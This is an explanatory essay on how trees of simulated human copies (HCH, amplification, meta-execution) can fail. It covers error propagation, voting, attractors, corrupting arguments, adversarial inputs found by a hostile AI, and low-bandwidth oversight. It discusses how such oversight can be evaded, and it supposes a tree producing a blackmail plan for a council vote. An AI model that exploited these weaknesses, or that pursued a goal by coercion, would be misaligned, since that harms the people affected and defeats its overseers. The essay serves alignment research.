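The risk to the root depends mainly on whether 10q is above or below 1. Each level down has ten times as many nodes where a failure can start, but each failure there is only q times as likely to reach the root. If 10q is above 1, the extra nodes outweigh the extra checking, and most of the risk comes from the bottom of the tree. At q = 0.5, where every parent catches half the bad answers it gets, the chance that the root is misled is 2% in a tree with six levels and over 99% in a tree with ten. If 10q is below 1, extra depth adds almost no risk, and most of the remaining risk is that the root or a node near it fails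 by itself.

With ten children per node, parents must catch more than 90% of the bad answers they receive before designers can deepen the tree without limit. With three children per node, catching just over two thirds is enough, but the tree needs more levels to hold the same number of copies.

In 2016, Christiano warned that careless amplification makes a system less reliable. He had in mind the worst case, q = 1, where any one bad member spoils the group's result. Ten helpers who each fail 1% of the time then make a group that fails nearly 10% of the time. If this repeats over several rounds, failure becomes almost certain, even if the initial failure rate is tiny.

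In a real tree, q, the chance that a corrupted answer fools the parent, would vary. A clumsy falsehood might fool one parent in a hundred, while an argument that has already convinced one copy of the overseer would very likely convince another. A parent could also compare ten answers and question the odd one out, which would lower q when one child has failed and raise it when several have failed in the same way. The model also covers only corruption that spreads upward, and it treats failures as independent.

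Christiano pointed out that a group of nodes can also go wrong while all its members behave well, so harm need not start with a failing node. Suppose one node asks "What does the user want?", gets a description of the user's values, and asks another copy which action is best according to that description. Both steps seem innocent, but together they make the system choose whichever action scores highest on an imperfect description, and it no longer checks with the user. He concluded that, besides being sensible, the overseer has to understand which kinds of optimisation cause this and avoid them.

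### Combining copies to remove rare failures

As an example of a rare failure, Christiano imagined that on one day in a million he has an irresistible urge to watch the world burn. Reliability amplification is meant to combine several copies of him into a group that has this urge on, say, only one day in a billion.

The simplest method is a majority vote among three copies. If failures are independent, the vote goes wrong only when at least two copies fail, which has probability 3ε²(1 − ε) + ε³, or roughly 3ε². A failure rate of one in a million therefore falls to about three in a trillion. If three voting copies replace each node in the tree above, the expected number of failures reaching the root drops from 1.1 to about 0.000003, even at q = 1. This requires three times as many copies.

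That calculation assumes there is one right answer that all sound copies agree on. "How much did the last tram line cost?" has one, but "Which design is more useful?" may have several good answers. Christiano therefore proposed a more elaborate procedure, in which three copies talk for a while and each proposes an answer. Each copy then approves as many proposals as it likes, and the group picks at random among the proposals with the most approvals.

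Two corrupted copies would defeat this, but the probability of that is only about 3ε². The more important case is one corrupted copy and two sound ones, which has a probability of about 3ε. If the group then chose at random, it would pick the bad proposal a third of the time, and its failure rate would be ε again. The group therefore improves on a single copy only if the sound copies can recognise each other, or recognise good answers, better than chance. If discussion cut the bad proposal's chance from one in three to one in thirty, the group would fail a tenth as often as a single copy. Christiano expected an improvement by some constant factor like this, and regarded the squared error rate as roughly the best case. At the other extreme, he imagined copies that choose at random among 99 good answers and one bad one and have no way of agreeing on which are good, so that voting cannot get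 their error rate below 1%.

Long tasks complicate voting. If three copies each have a plan for the transit system and vote on the first step, they commit to one copy's plan, and if that copy fails later, the other two may not know how to continue. They therefore have to work out a joint plan that any of them could carry on. Their abilities must also be roughly equal, because a corrupted copy much cleverer than the others could steer them towards failures too subtle for them to see. Criticising one another's proposals also leaves the copies less time to work on the question.

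Reliability amplification thus costs some capability, while ordinary amplification gains capability and loses reliability. Christiano worked out when alternating the two leaves a system better off on both counts. Suppose ordinary amplification adds Δ′ units of capability and multiplies the failure rate by R′, while reliability amplification costs Δ units and divides the failure rate by R. The combination makes progress if

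Δ′ / log R′ > Δ / log R.

For example, suppose each round of ordinary amplification raises capability by 3 units and makes failures 10 times as common, while each round of reliability amplification lowers it by 4 units and makes failures 100 times rarer. Two ordinary rounds followed by one reliability round would then raise capability by 2 units and leave the failure rate unchanged. Christiano thought it quite plausible, though not certain, that real procedures would meet the condition. If they don't, he wrote, cascading failures could be fatal to the whole idea of building a powerful safe agent out of weaker ones.

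### When every copy fails at once

None of this helps against a failure that all the copies share. If a clever argument convinces Christiano to sabotage the group, it will also convince ten copies of him.

Even very rare shared failures can account for most of the risk. If the model also includes a one in a hundred million chance that a node's question corrupts every copy that reads it, single copies are hardly affected, since their random failures are a hundred times more common. Trios, however, remove nearly all the random failures but none of the shared ones. At q = 1, the expected number of failures reaching the root is about 0.011, more than 3,000 times the figure for independent failures alone. It would still be 0.011 if each trio were replaced with a group of a hundred.

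Readers of Christiano's proposal asked why failures would be independent, since a person would presumably go wrong in response to something in particular. One noted that combining three identical agents is no use. Christiano's formal statement concerns a collection of possible agents, of which a fraction ε are bad and the rest behave well on every input. The group consists of three agents drawn at random. This fits a lapse that affects one copy but not another, such as an urge to cause destruction. It fits a flaw in a trained model badly, because three copies of one network have the same weights, and therefore the same flaws, so they amount to a single draw. Designers could train three models separately, but models trained on the same person's answers would still share whatever weaknesses they inherited from that person.

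Christiano noted that training by reward offers some protection against random lapses. If rewards range from 0 to 1, an overseer who fails 1% of the time shifts the average reward for an action by at most 0.01, which is too little to make a terrible action look attractive. The protection disappears if the overseer always fails on the same answer, because the average reward for that answer is then wrong.

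People who build safety measures for AI face a similar problem at a larger scale. Some use "defence in depth", which means stacking several safety techniques because no single one guarantees safety. Dung and Mai's *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* examines whether these techniques fail independently or together. Copies of one person are more likely to fail together because they were made to be alike.

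To address shared failures, Christiano proposes security amplification, which tries to break a dangerous input into pieces that are each harmless. We can't judge whether this can work from what voting can achieve.

### Attractors

Charlie Steiner, another writer on AI safety, argued that adversarial inputs are a somewhat misleading model for the failures of HCH. They are almost impossible to eliminate, but they probably won't turn up unless something powerful is searching for them. He worried more about attractors, patterns of thought that tend to restore and repeat themselves once present in a tree. These can arise from ordinary human nature, without an outside attacker.

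In Steiner's version of HCH, each simulated person has about two weeks to answer a question. He defines an attractor as a fairly small set of messages where a person who receives one writes another from the same set. For example, if reading something very sad makes the person write something very sad, the next copy who reads it will do the same.

The definition is clearest for the first question each node asks, because no answers have come back yet and the question depends only on the one before it. Some of these attractors would stop the tree from finishing. For example, a copy asked about malaria vaccines might ask about anti-malarial drugs, and a copy asked about those drugs might ask about vaccines. Designers can catch such loops with a limit on time or depth.

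Answers are harder to analyse, because a node's answer depends on its own question and on several replies. Steiner therefore describes "probable" attractors, which reproduce themselves with high probability at each level and so last for some number of levels. A pattern with a 90% chance of surviving each level has a 53% chance of surviving six levels. If the chance at each level is 99%, the chance of surviving all six is 94%.

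A pattern lasts if it can repair itself. Steiner thinks a sequence of flashing lights that brainwashes viewers into passing it on would be a terrible attractor, because one small copying mistake would break it. A gloomy mood, by contrast, survives rewording. The longest-lasting patterns should therefore look like exaggerated forms of ordinary human nature, and he suggests several: a way of framing a problem, an emotional tone, an argument that everyone should be working on something else, a joke too good to keep to oneself, and a seductive conspiracy theory.

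In the transit tree, the root might ask what could go wrong with design B. The copy that receives the question could take it to be about disasters and ask its own helpers about derailments, fires and lawsuits. The helpers would describe those dangers, and the root would read a frightening summary. Every statement in it could be true, and every copy would still be cooperating, yet the same copies might have produced a calm comparison if the first question had been worded differently. In the numerical model, a framing like this has a q close to 1, because the parent has no reason to treat it as an error.

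False alarms about emergencies can also spread up the tree. A commenter on the student's essay argued that a faithful copy of a decent person won't always do its assigned task. If the copy knew that answering "42" would save the world and that any other answer would doom it, it would answer "42" when asked for the capital of France, and the overseer would want it to. Every node has the same sense of what counts as an emergency, so a false alarm that persuades one copy to drop its task is well suited to persuading the copy above.

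Steiner presents most of this as speculation. He says a tree might also have good attractors, in which careful answers encourage more careful answers, but he sees no reason to expect one pattern of good reasoning to work for every question. He also thinks bad attractors are easier to remove than adversarial inputs, because changes to the system tend to wipe them out. A different overseer or different instructions might be enough. Similar patterns do exist in language models, including when two copies of one model talk to each other, as the forum post *models have some pretty funny attractor states* describes.

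The philosophy student accepted Steiner's point, provided that no part of the tree creates an adversary. Another commenter doubted that adversaries could be left out, because a hostile AI outside the tree could search for a message that looks innocent but leads some node, several steps later, to generate a corrupting question. The student replied that he had imagined a world in which no such attacker had access to HCH. Attractors therefore seem the more likely danger for a tree that answers its owners' research questions in isolation, while a tree that reads text from strangers has to withstand both attractors and attackers.

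### How the tree selects what spreads

Christiano also worried that patterns passing through a group of nodes might become powerful agents with their own goals. Some patterns get repeated and others don't, and this selection pressure could produce agents, much as evolution produced creatures that make plans by selecting for what reproduces.

Suppose each node in the tree with six levels below the root receives ten messages and passes up the one it finds most compelling. The message that reaches the root is then the most compelling of the million that started at the bottom, even though no node compares more than ten. This is the selection the fraudster applied to a thousand versions of his begging letter, except that it is unintended and covers a thousand times as many messages. It is an excellent way to find the truth if truth is what makes messages compelling, but if flattery or alarm also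 helps, the root will probably receive a message with plenty of both.

Real nodes would behave less simply. They have been asked specific questions, and a copy that needs construction costs will discard most messages about anything else. Selection also needs variety, and careful copies may produce few unusual messages. But selection pressure grows with the size of the tree, and Christiano has considered idealised trees with as many as 10¹⁰⁰ people, in which selection could be much stronger than the selection that produced humans.

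To illustrate the danger, the student contrasted being converted by a library book picked at random with being converted by one that an adversary picked for you. A message inside a tree falls somewhere between the two, because nobody chooses it in order to convert the root, but it isn't random either.

Christiano thought this problem could probably be solved by applying reliability and security amplification to groups as well as individuals. He also called it complicated and confusing, and said the main thing missing was a way to analyse it. Nobody in these exchanges estimated how often patterns would spread in a tree of people, or how far.

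### Is ordinary research any safer?

A commenter on Steiner's post gave what they considered the best argument for systems based on imitation. If people could plausibly find a way to make AI safe, then a sufficiently reliable and amplified imitation of those people will find it too. If the imitation is bound to end in error or in some strange attractor, then so is our own research, and we lose nothing by relying on the imitation.

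Steiner agreed that a person's thinking may also have attractors, since people get stuck in a way of thinking for years. But he listed several differences between a tree and a person thinking over time. A tree is a psychological monoculture, because all its members share one person's blind spots. Its members pass each other much less information than a researcher remembers from one day to the next. They are also expected to return an answer, whereas a researcher can go to bed with a half-formed idea.

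The commenter thought the last of these was not a real constraint, because the participants decide what counts as an answer. Someone could ask for the most useful thoughts on AI safety that a million rounds of work can produce. The copy that receives this question asks another copy for the result of 999,999 rounds, studies the reply and spends its remaining time improving on it. The drawback is that each copy has to learn earlier results from a text instead of remembering them, and loses any intuitions that nobody managed to write down. If two weeks is too short for that, each copy can have more time.

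At two weeks a round, that chain amounts to more than 38,000 years of research. No human research programme has depended on one mind for so long, or on a written handover every fortnight. A mistaken idea that the overseer finds irresistible has a million chances to appear, and once one copy writes it down, every later copy is just as susceptible to it. In ordinary research, a rival with different prejudices or an experiment may refute such an idea. Copies that only think and write have no experiments to correct them unless the designers provide some.

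The commenter's remedy for monoculture was to imitate many people, for instance a whole research community writing on a forum. Another participant pointed out that the "human" in a practical system would probably be a team of researchers with software and outside advice, rather than one individual. Imitating a mixed group would help considerably with quirks that belong to one person, but much less with weaknesses that most people share. If an argument convinces one researcher in ten, and their susceptibilities are independent, the chance that it convinces all five members of a group is one in 100,000. If the group is five copies of a single researcher, the chance is one in ten.

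Large imitations carry a risk that ordinary research does not, and the commenter came to regard it as serious. An imitator predicts what a certain office in the real world would produce, but a hostile AI might have taken over that office and be writing its reports. A faithful predictor assigns that possibility some probability, so it sometimes produces what the hostile AI would have written. The risk is proportional to the chance of a takeover per unit of time multiplied by how much the system amplifies the people it imitates. This is also why the commenter would not put the whole world into the imitation.

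Both sides of this argument assume that the people would do well enough by themselves. Another reader of Steiner's post thought HCH was more likely to fail for a more mundane reason: it is essentially a giant bureaucracy, and people are bad at running those. Steiner doubted that a tree could correct a poor starting point in philosophy. An overseer stuck in an unproductive frame of mind brings it to every node, interprets the replies through it, and has only two weeks to escape it. Asking the copies for arguments that might change the overseer's mind doesn't clearly help, because the copies may return the arguments that spread best.

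Human fallibility is not by itself a special objection to imitation, since every alternative also depends on fallible people. But the comparison with our own research doesn't show that copies working from short notes will recover from error as well as a community of different people who remember what they did last month. Designers could narrow the gap by letting nodes send each other longer, more detailed messages, but those would also leave more room for a corrupting argument.

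## Limiting what each node sees

Christiano's main defence against shared failures, which voting can't remove, is security amplification. The version he proposed in an October 2016 essay gives each node less to read. If each node reads only a few words of the contractor's report, the argument on page forty may never reach any node in a form that could persuade it.

The group may take a day to answer a question that a single copy answers in a second, so developers distil the group into a faster model and repeat the process with copies of that model. Each generation should inherit fewer of the overseer's weaknesses than the last, even if it becomes no cleverer. The process can't help if random inputs often corrupt the overseer, so the overseer has to be fairly secure from the start. The process also removes only inherited failures, so developers would still have to deal separately with those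 that imperfect learning adds.

### Interpreting a sentence that nobody reads

Christiano proposed a method called meta-execution. Nodes work on messages that each contain a little text and some pointers to other messages or to other copies. A node can pass on a pointer without opening it, like a labeled, sealed envelope. It can also open a pointer, create a new copy, send a copy a message and read the reply, or finish by returning an answer.

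Dai asked to see this done on an ambiguous sentence. It begins "Some of the undisciplined children in his class" and goes on to say that they "couldn't sit still for more than a few seconds at a time". Christiano sketched the procedure roughly as follows:

1. The first node receives a request for the meaning of the sentence whose words are in the list [X]. It knows that there is a list but hasn't seen the words.
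2. It considers every place where the list could be cut in two. For each cut, it asks for the plausible meanings of each part.
3. The copies that receive the parts cut them again, until a part is a single word, which one copy reads.
4. On the way back up, a node receives pointers to two meanings and asks what they could mean together, and how plausible that is.

For the cut after "class", a node might learn that the first part refers to [y] and implies [x], and that the second part implies [z] and attributes [w] to its subject. It can combine these into "[x] and [z] are true, and [w] is true of [y]" without knowing that [y] is a group of children or that [w] involves sitting still. Other copies judge how plausible the result is by working out its consequences or by checking how often people use similar constructions.

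Dai had a second reading in mind, that the undisciplined children in general tended to be restless. Christiano wasn't sure the tree could find it without searching a very large collection of text or deliberately trying nearby meanings that the writer might have confused with this one. He also didn't write out the whole tree, which grows exponentially with the length of the sentence. For a sentence of twenty words, the copies would have to interpret more than a billion phrases (3¹⁹) if each of them started from scratch. But only 210 of those phrases are different, so the work is manageable if copies can reuse answers.

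No node, even a corrupted one, can alter a message that another node has written. When a copy answers a question, the system keeps both the copy that remembers the exchange and the original, which doesn't. A node therefore only has to work out what reply would be accurate and helpful, without worrying about who else relies on a document. The first node starts with a fixed budget of, say, a billion operations and has to give part of it to any copy it consults, which stops loops like the one about malaria vaccines and drugs.

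Some nodes read raw pieces of the input. What the rest see depends on both the input and how other nodes have processed it. Those other nodes try not to write anything that would corrupt another node. An attacker controls only the input, and Christiano hopes that overcoming the nodes' precautions will take a lot of extra work.

### High and low bandwidth

William Saunders, who posts as William_S, distinguished two descriptions of the overseer in Christiano's writing. Under high-bandwidth oversight, a node has between fifteen minutes and a day and can read whatever it has time for. Under low-bandwidth oversight, the question a node reads and the replies it gets must all come from a finite set of inputs.

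If the set of inputs is finite, developers could in principle record what the overseer does with each one and replace the overseer with a lookup table. Saunders concluded that anyone who doubts that a huge tree of lookups could do some task should also doubt that a low-bandwidth tree could do it. A small enough set has the advantage that people can check it. This weakens Dai's doubt that people could find every hole before a cleverer attacker does, because the attacker can't find a hole if the set contains none.

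Saunders had mostly been thinking of the high-bandwidth version, which is easier to picture and which developers could start building immediately. He came to believe that Christiano's plan relied on the low-bandwidth version, which made him more nervous about whether it would work. He warned readers not to judge the plan plausible by imagining capable people reading freely and then adding Christiano's optimism, which is about nodes that can read very little. Christiano thought other techniques might make a high-bandwidth tree secure, by training the finished model to avoid the worst failures even if its overseer is insecure.

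### The argument from simpler pieces

Suppose we can measure how complex a question is. Let kA be the complexity of the simplest question that corrupts a single copy, and let k0 be the complexity of basic questions, which are too simple to break down further. Christiano's argument then runs:

1. Nodes can break any question more complex than k0 into strictly simpler pieces.
2. All the basic questions are safe, so kA is greater than k0.
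3. When a question of complexity kA reaches the group, each node sees only pieces less complex than kA, and by definition these can't corrupt it.
4. The simplest question that corrupts the group is therefore more complex than kA.
5. A group made of such groups is harder still to corrupt, and so on, until no attacker could find a corrupting question.

The argument also requires a group to behave well whenever all its members do. This isn't guaranteed, as the two innocent questions about the user's values showed.

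When complexity is measured in bits, each extra bit doubles the search needed to find a question. If kA is 40 bits and each round breaks questions into pieces at least 5 bits simpler, the group would be safe from any question below 45 bits after one round and below 90 bits after ten. Each round would multiply the attacker's work by 32, so ten rounds would raise a blind search for a particular question from about a trillion attempts to about 10²⁷. Christiano wanted this kind of growth because adding a fixed amount of work per round would take far too many rounds to provide much protection.

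### Complexity as rarity

Christiano defined the complexity of a question Q as

k(Q) = −log µ(Q),

where µ(Q) is the probability that a well-meaning process would produce Q. He imagined someone asking him for a random question. He would choose at random among all the strategies he could use that aren't actively evil, such as typing random characters, asking about an event in his life, or dividing up the possible questions and flipping coins. Half the time, he would think of a question, imagine a tree answering it, and take one of the subquestions that came up. With logarithms to base 2, a question that this process produces one time in a thousand has a complexity of about 10 bits, and a one-in-a-million question has about 20. Complexity in this sense has little to do with difficulty. "What is the meaning of life?" is very simple, while three words that nobody would normally put together are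 complex.

The definition explains how a subquestion can be simpler than the question it came from. Suppose every question has N subquestions, and that Q′ is a subquestion of several possible parents Q₁, Q₂ and so on. The process reaches Q′ through the parent Qᵢ if it decides to take a subquestion (probability ½), thinks of Qᵢ (probability µ(Qᵢ)), and then picks Q′ from the N subquestions (probability 1/N). Adding up the parents, and remembering that other strategies might also produce Q′, we get

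µ(Q′) > Σ µ(Qᵢ) / 2N.

The subquestion Q′ is simpler than its actual parent Q if µ(Q′) is greater than µ(Q). The formula guarantees this as long as Q has at most 1/(2N) of the total probability of the possible parents. If N is 16, that fraction is 1/32, or 2⁻⁵, so someone who saw only the subquestion should have at most a 1 in 32 chance of guessing the parent. The subquestion therefore has to leave out about 5 bits of information about the parent.

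Christiano's example is the subquestion "When did [a] happen?", which could come up in deciding whether [a] helped cause the Great Depression, whether it was a consequence of the Spanish flu, or many other things. If the subquestion has 1,000 equally likely parent questions, it is at least 31 times as probable as any one of them, and so about 5 bits simpler. If it has only ten, the formula doesn't guarantee that it is any simpler. A subquestion that repeats the contractor's whole argument has practically one parent, so a node gains no protection by asking it. A subquestion must discard 5 bits just to break even, so the earlier calculation's gain of 5 bits per round would require every subquestion to discard about 10.

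Christiano extended the definition to nodes that choose at random. If the tree asks Q with probability η(Q), the amount of selection behind Q is log(η(Q)/µ(Q)), and the complexity of the whole distribution is the largest such value. An attacker who can make the tree always ask a question that has a one-in-a-billion probability under µ achieves about 30 bits of selection. If the nodes' random choices mean the tree asks that question only one time in a thousand, the attacker achieves about 20 bits.

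Christiano wrote that there was "no way" the definition was the right one, and he expected that researchers could find a better one. He thought they would need a way to break up questions so that any small set of subquestions could have come from a much larger set of parent questions, and he invited others to work on it.

Rarity is also a flawed measure of safety, because the number of bits measures how long a blind search would take, and attackers don't search blindly. The fraudster with the begging letters, for example, starts from letters that have already brought in money. The argument works only if all the questions that a well-meaning process often produces are safe, however the attacker arrives at them. People can at least partly test this.

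### How many questions people could test

For the test, Christiano had in mind a thoughtful futurist or AI researcher briefed on every known problem. A tester who produces a question every 30 seconds for 40 hours a week gets through about 200,000 a year, so ten testers would need 50 years to get through 100 million random questions. But Christiano guessed that testers who looked for dangerous questions would find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling would, which would cut the work to between about three weeks and five years. Testers could also generate many questions at a time and try only the suspicious ones on the overseer.

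He concluded that he would feel "pretty safe" assuming that none of 10⁸ questions was corrupting, and "pretty unsafe" with a number like 10³⁰. He didn't know where between the two the danger would begin. Nobody had run the search, so these numbers reflect only his confidence.

Saunders worked out roughly how much a node could read at each end of the range:

| What the node reads | 10⁸ possibilities | 10³⁰ possibilities |
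|---|---|---|
| Typical English text | 10 words | 38 words |
| Any words from a vocabulary of 10,000 | 2 words | 7 words |
| Any lowercase letters | 5 letters | 20 letters |
| Pixels in 16 shades of grey | 6 pixels | 24 pixels |

The limits are looser for typical English because most sequences of words never occur in it. But the figures are calculated as if each word were a choice among about six equally likely candidates, which probably overstates how predictable English is. On that assumption, Dai's twenty-word sentence is one of about 10¹⁶ possibilities, well into the range where Christiano didn't know what to expect.

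To keep a node's possible inputs within 10⁸, the ten words must cover the question and all the replies it reads. If the question and three replies each came from a set of 10⁸, there would be 10³² possible combinations. An argument spread over four harmless-looking messages could then corrupt the node even if testers had approved each message separately.

A random test also can't show that every question is safe. If a test of 100 million random questions finds none that corrupt the overseer, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about three in 100 million do. But a particular question that the process produces once in 100 million tries has a 37% chance of never appearing in the test. A tester might also fail to notice that a question has corrupted the overseer, especially if the effect is a subtle change of opinion. Testing a trained copy instead of a person would be much faster, but someone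 would still have to judge its answers.

### A magic phrase

Christiano tried the defence on three hypothetical weaknesses, looking for an obstruction, which is a weakness that a round of security amplification doesn't make much harder to exploit.

In Christiano's simplest case, a copy fails whenever it sees or even thinks of the phrase "not playing solitaire". Nobody knows this, so nobody can filter the phrase out. He wanted a defence that works even if nobody discovers the weakness, since the attacker may be cleverer than the defenders.

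Under meta-execution, no node reads a message that contains the phrase. One node sees "not", another "playing" and another "solitaire", and the nodes above them handle something like "the assertion that [x] lacks property [y]". But nodes also write text, and one might produce the phrase by itself. Nodes can't deliberately avoid a phrase they don't know about, but they can vary their wording at random so that an attacker can't control exactly what they write.

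Suppose a node chooses at random among ten equally good options for each of the three words, so it writes the phrase one time in a thousand. If three copies choose separately and take a majority vote, the vote fails about three times in a million. Random wording makes the copies' failures independent instead of shared, so reliability amplification can remove most of them.

The attacker's best response is to create a situation in which the phrase is the natural thing to write, such as a story in which a man tells his wife that he is busy with his favourite one-player card game while she can see him reading the newspaper. Christiano thought that arranging this would be quite a bit harder than typing three words. The defence can't help if the phrase is a common one, such as "one more", but an overseer with that weakness was too insecure to begin with.

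Splitting a thousand-word message into single words seems to require a huge amount of computation, so Christiano proposed doing it gradually. One round of amplification splits messages into sentences, and a later round splits sentences into words.

### An unreasonably compelling argument

Suppose that hearing human arguments usually makes the overseer's beliefs more accurate. The tree, however, has to judge arguments from something cleverer than any human, and some of these might convince the overseer of almost anything, true or not. Reading the words separately doesn't prevent this, because the tree still has to judge the argument at some point.

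Christiano suggested judging an argument abstractly. A node might see only the question "Does [x] follow from [a] and [b]?" and ask other copies about the parts. The contractor's report may be stirring as a whole, but a node that sees only its bare claims will more easily notice that "design A is newer" doesn't imply "design A is cheaper to run". Christiano believed that people can find procedures of this kind that are more accurate than their immediate reactions, though he regarded this as a question for experiment.

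He also needed a way to tell when an argument is unreasonably convincing. If you learned that you were going to hear an argument, evaluate it correctly and end up believing X, you could believe X now. So an evaluation has gone wrong if, once you fully understood how it worked, you would not think it should have persuaded you. A copy can therefore review a record of the evaluation, such as "I accepted [x] because it followed from [a] and [b]". If a bad argument survives the review, either a single step conceals a bad inference, and nodes can break that step down further, or the reviewer has misjudged how the steps fit together, and a review of the review may reveal the mistake.

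But an argument might convince the copy that evaluates it, the copy that reviews the evaluation, the copy that reviews the review, and so on without end. Christiano called such an argument a fixed point. If one exists, corrupting the system will never be harder than finding it, however many rounds of security amplification the designers carry out.

Christiano had trouble thinking of a plausible example. He also wasn't sure such an argument should be called unreasonable, since an argument that survives every review seems to convince people for reasons they endorse. But a mistaken belief about what counts as good evidence might be enough to produce a fixed point. Suppose the overseer believes that detailed forecasts are more reliable than rough ones, and the contractor supplies passenger numbers for every stop and every hour of the next thirty years. One copy accepts the forecast because it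 is so detailed, and every later reviewer agrees that this is a good reason. The overseer might disown a decision based on that forecast if given more time and information. Reviews add time, but may never supply the information that would correct the belief, such as a record of how earlier forecasts turned out.

Christiano thought the defence would more likely fail earlier, because nodes might not be able to judge arguments piece by piece at all. They would then have to read whole arguments, as people do now.

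### A broken intuition

A person may sometimes answer a question within twenty seconds without being able to break the judgement into parts or say where it came from. Most such answers may be right, but Christiano imagined a person panicking and answering irrationally in response to a thought experiment about simulations and torture. An attacker could try to make an important decision depend on that answer.

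The tree can't look inside the intuition, but it can change how it uses the answers that intuition gives. It can ask many versions of the question, varying the details at random. Other nodes can examine the question without answering it and look for reasons to distrust intuition in that case. The tree can also compare answers across a range of similar questions and treat each one as evidence, so a copy's horror at some idea would count as substantial evidence without settling the matter.

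These measures should work well against flaws that depend on how a question is worded. If two versions out of twenty produce panic and the other eighteen produce a calm answer, something about those two is probably at fault. But if the intuition itself is wrong, all twenty versions will produce the same answer, and the agreement will look like strong evidence. In Dai's example of the creatures in the computer game, we could vary their number, appearance and the kind of machine they live on, but the answers would still come from the same feelings about killing. A node might notice that duplicates are outside normal human experience and give the intuition less weight, but then the tree needs some other way to reach an answer.

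Christiano replied that if a supposed flaw passes all these tests, it isn't clear on what grounds we call it a flaw. He said much the same about the fixed point, though he added that we shouldn't necessarily rest comfortably. But his reply comes close to defining an error as something the tree can detect. If Dai is right that human judgement is sensible only in a small region, then the overseer's intuitions and standards for checking them could both be wrong outside it.

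### Why meta-execution is not enough on its own

In a 2016 essay, Christiano said he was most uncertain about whether meta-execution could work at all. He later added a note saying he still found the basic approach to security amplification plausible, but that it was now clear meta-execution couldn't work on its own.

Christiano doesn't explain why in the note. Judging from his discussions with Dai, the most likely reason is that some useful knowledge can't be broken into pieces. Christiano gave the example of a random circuit of twenty logic gates in a sealed box. You can feed it inputs and watch the outputs, but at some point you have to guess and check. Dai's example was a person who translates well but can only access the knowledge behind it by translating. A machine learning system can learn such rules by trial and error. A tree that only splits questions can't match it, so the tree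 has to use some rules that work for no reason anyone can see.

The complexity argument doesn't protect against such a rule, because nodes can't split it into simpler pieces and check those. Christiano accepted that each such rule would need its own safety argument. He thought the main danger was a rule that itself pursued some goal. But a rule that pursued a goal would need some internal structure, which the nodes might be able to examine. He was still working on this problem.

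He proposed splitting tasks even when they require abilities that people can't break down, and accepting the loss of those abilities. After enough rounds, the tree might have no knowledge of French and have to suggest consulting a dictionary. It could still learn to use outside sources, including human experts, as long as it weighed their value against the risk of reading what they write. This would in effect replace the original overseer with a much more limited person who can respond only to the billion most common questions.

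It is unclear whether enough copies of that limited person could reason about everything that matters. In a follow-up, *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano raises the same question about people in general: whether large enough teams can carry out arbitrarily complicated reasoning, or whether some kinds of reasoning work but are fundamentally beyond human understanding. He proposes a formal test, which a question-answering system passes if it is better informed than any particular simpler computation. If enough copies of the limited person can do arbitrarily complicated reasoning, the basic questions they answer form a small core for all reasoning, and applying a table of those answers often enough could produce arbitrarily sophisticated behaviour. Christiano thought that, if amplification works well, there is about an even chance that it will use a core that people explicitly understand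 rather than a messy one learned from humans.

Splitting questions can also introduce new mistakes. Dai compared meta-execution to programming, where people can easily divide a task in the wrong way. When he asked how a tree would recover from such a mistake, Saunders suggested running several versions of a question with different approaches. Dai replied that this wouldn't help if linguists were all mistaken about some concept, because everyone who wrote or followed the instructions would share the mistake. Saunders agreed, and suggested tracing a bad translation back through the tree to the node that caused it. Dai doubted this was practical. A programmer can see when an intermediate result makes no sense, but a node that sees only a fragment usually can't.

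Researchers seem to have largely stopped discussing the idea. A commenter on Christiano's essay searched the forum LessWrong and found just one passing reference to security amplification or meta-execution in the previous three years. Another replied that the approach sounded like building a bureaucracy out of well-behaved agents, and that such a bureaucracy wouldn't necessarily behave well. When Dai asked Hubinger about low-bandwidth overseers, Hubinger doubted that they could compete with less restricted systems.

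## What is lost when each node sees little

Dai (2018), in *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, doubted that low-bandwidth overseers would even be helpful. A system is corrigible if it is disposed to help the person it serves, keep them informed and leave them able to correct it. Christiano's plan relies on the overseer having this disposition and on the tree preserving it. In Dai's view, nodes that read large pieces of a task risk corruption, while nodes that read only small pieces lose whatever the overseer knows but can't put into words, and some of that knowledge may be what makes the overseer helpful.

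### Translation in pieces

Dai reasoned by analogy with his translator, who can use their knowledge only by translating. That knowledge is stored in the connections of their brain's large neural network, and to draw on it they have to see whole sentences in context, as they did when learning.

Suppose a low-bandwidth tree has to translate a letter that a contractor wrote to the city in French. One sentence says that a supplier "m'a posé un lapin", literally "put me a rabbit", which means that he didn't turn up. A node that reads only "lapin" translates it as "rabbit". The tree can still recover the idiom, because one node can read all four words, and Christiano's sketch of the procedure includes asking whether a phrase is likely to be an idiom.

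But suppose the letter's writer complains for two pages about late payment and then thanks the city warmly for its promptness. A human translator notices the sarcasm at once. In the tree, one node reports that the last line expresses thanks and another reports that an earlier paragraph describes a delay, but the tree misses the sarcasm unless some node asks whether the two fit together. The tree could check every pair of passages this way, but it would then need similar checks for tone, politeness and everything else translators notice without trying, and nobody has a complete list of those things.

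Saunders agreed that a node can't use its understanding of a context it doesn't see. It can imagine sentences in which its word would be ambiguous, but it can't find out whether any of them is the one in the letter.

Christiano accepted that translations would get worse. Dai then asked how a tree could match the best machine translator of the time, given an overseer who translates better than the machine. The only way he could see was for each copy to act as a "human transistor" and carry out one tiny step of the machine's calculation, without using the overseer's knowledge of either language. Christiano thought the tree could instead turn the text into an explicit account of its meaning, then write that meaning in the other language. He had often tried to split tasks that others thought hard to split, and said it seemed very hard to get stuck. That is weak evidence, because he was proposing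 ways to split tasks, not testing them with people.

### From translation to helpfulness

To split a request well, a node has to understand what it means, know how to fulfil it and try to be helpful. Dai thought people have knowledge of all three that they can't articulate. He noticed that when he tries to be helpful, he builds a picture of the user from what he knows about them and about people in general. He uses this picture to interpret the request, then looks for an action that balances the request, the user's values and, most importantly, the user's control. He couldn't fully explain how he forms the picture or strikes the balance.

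Someone with a shallow grasp of a language often doesn't notice when a sentence has two meanings. Dai therefore expected a low-bandwidth tree to interpret requests too literally without detecting the error.

Suppose the mayor asks the tree to get design B through the council. A human assistant knows that this means making a good case for it. A tree might ask what each councillor wants, what each one fears, and which of these things the city controls. Someone preparing an honest presentation might ask the same questions, but a node that combines the answers could produce a plan that amounts to blackmail. Another node could ask whether the mayor would approve, but to answer, the tree needs a good picture of the mayor, which it also has to assemble from fragments.

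One commenter compared this to helping a very awkward friend who reads clever replies from slips of paper on dates. You can easily tell him to leave the slips at home, but it is much harder to explain what is wrong with them in a way that lets him avoid similar mistakes. The commenter feared that passing a person's judgement through many well-meaning assistants like this friend would distort it badly.

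### Two meanings of "corrigible"

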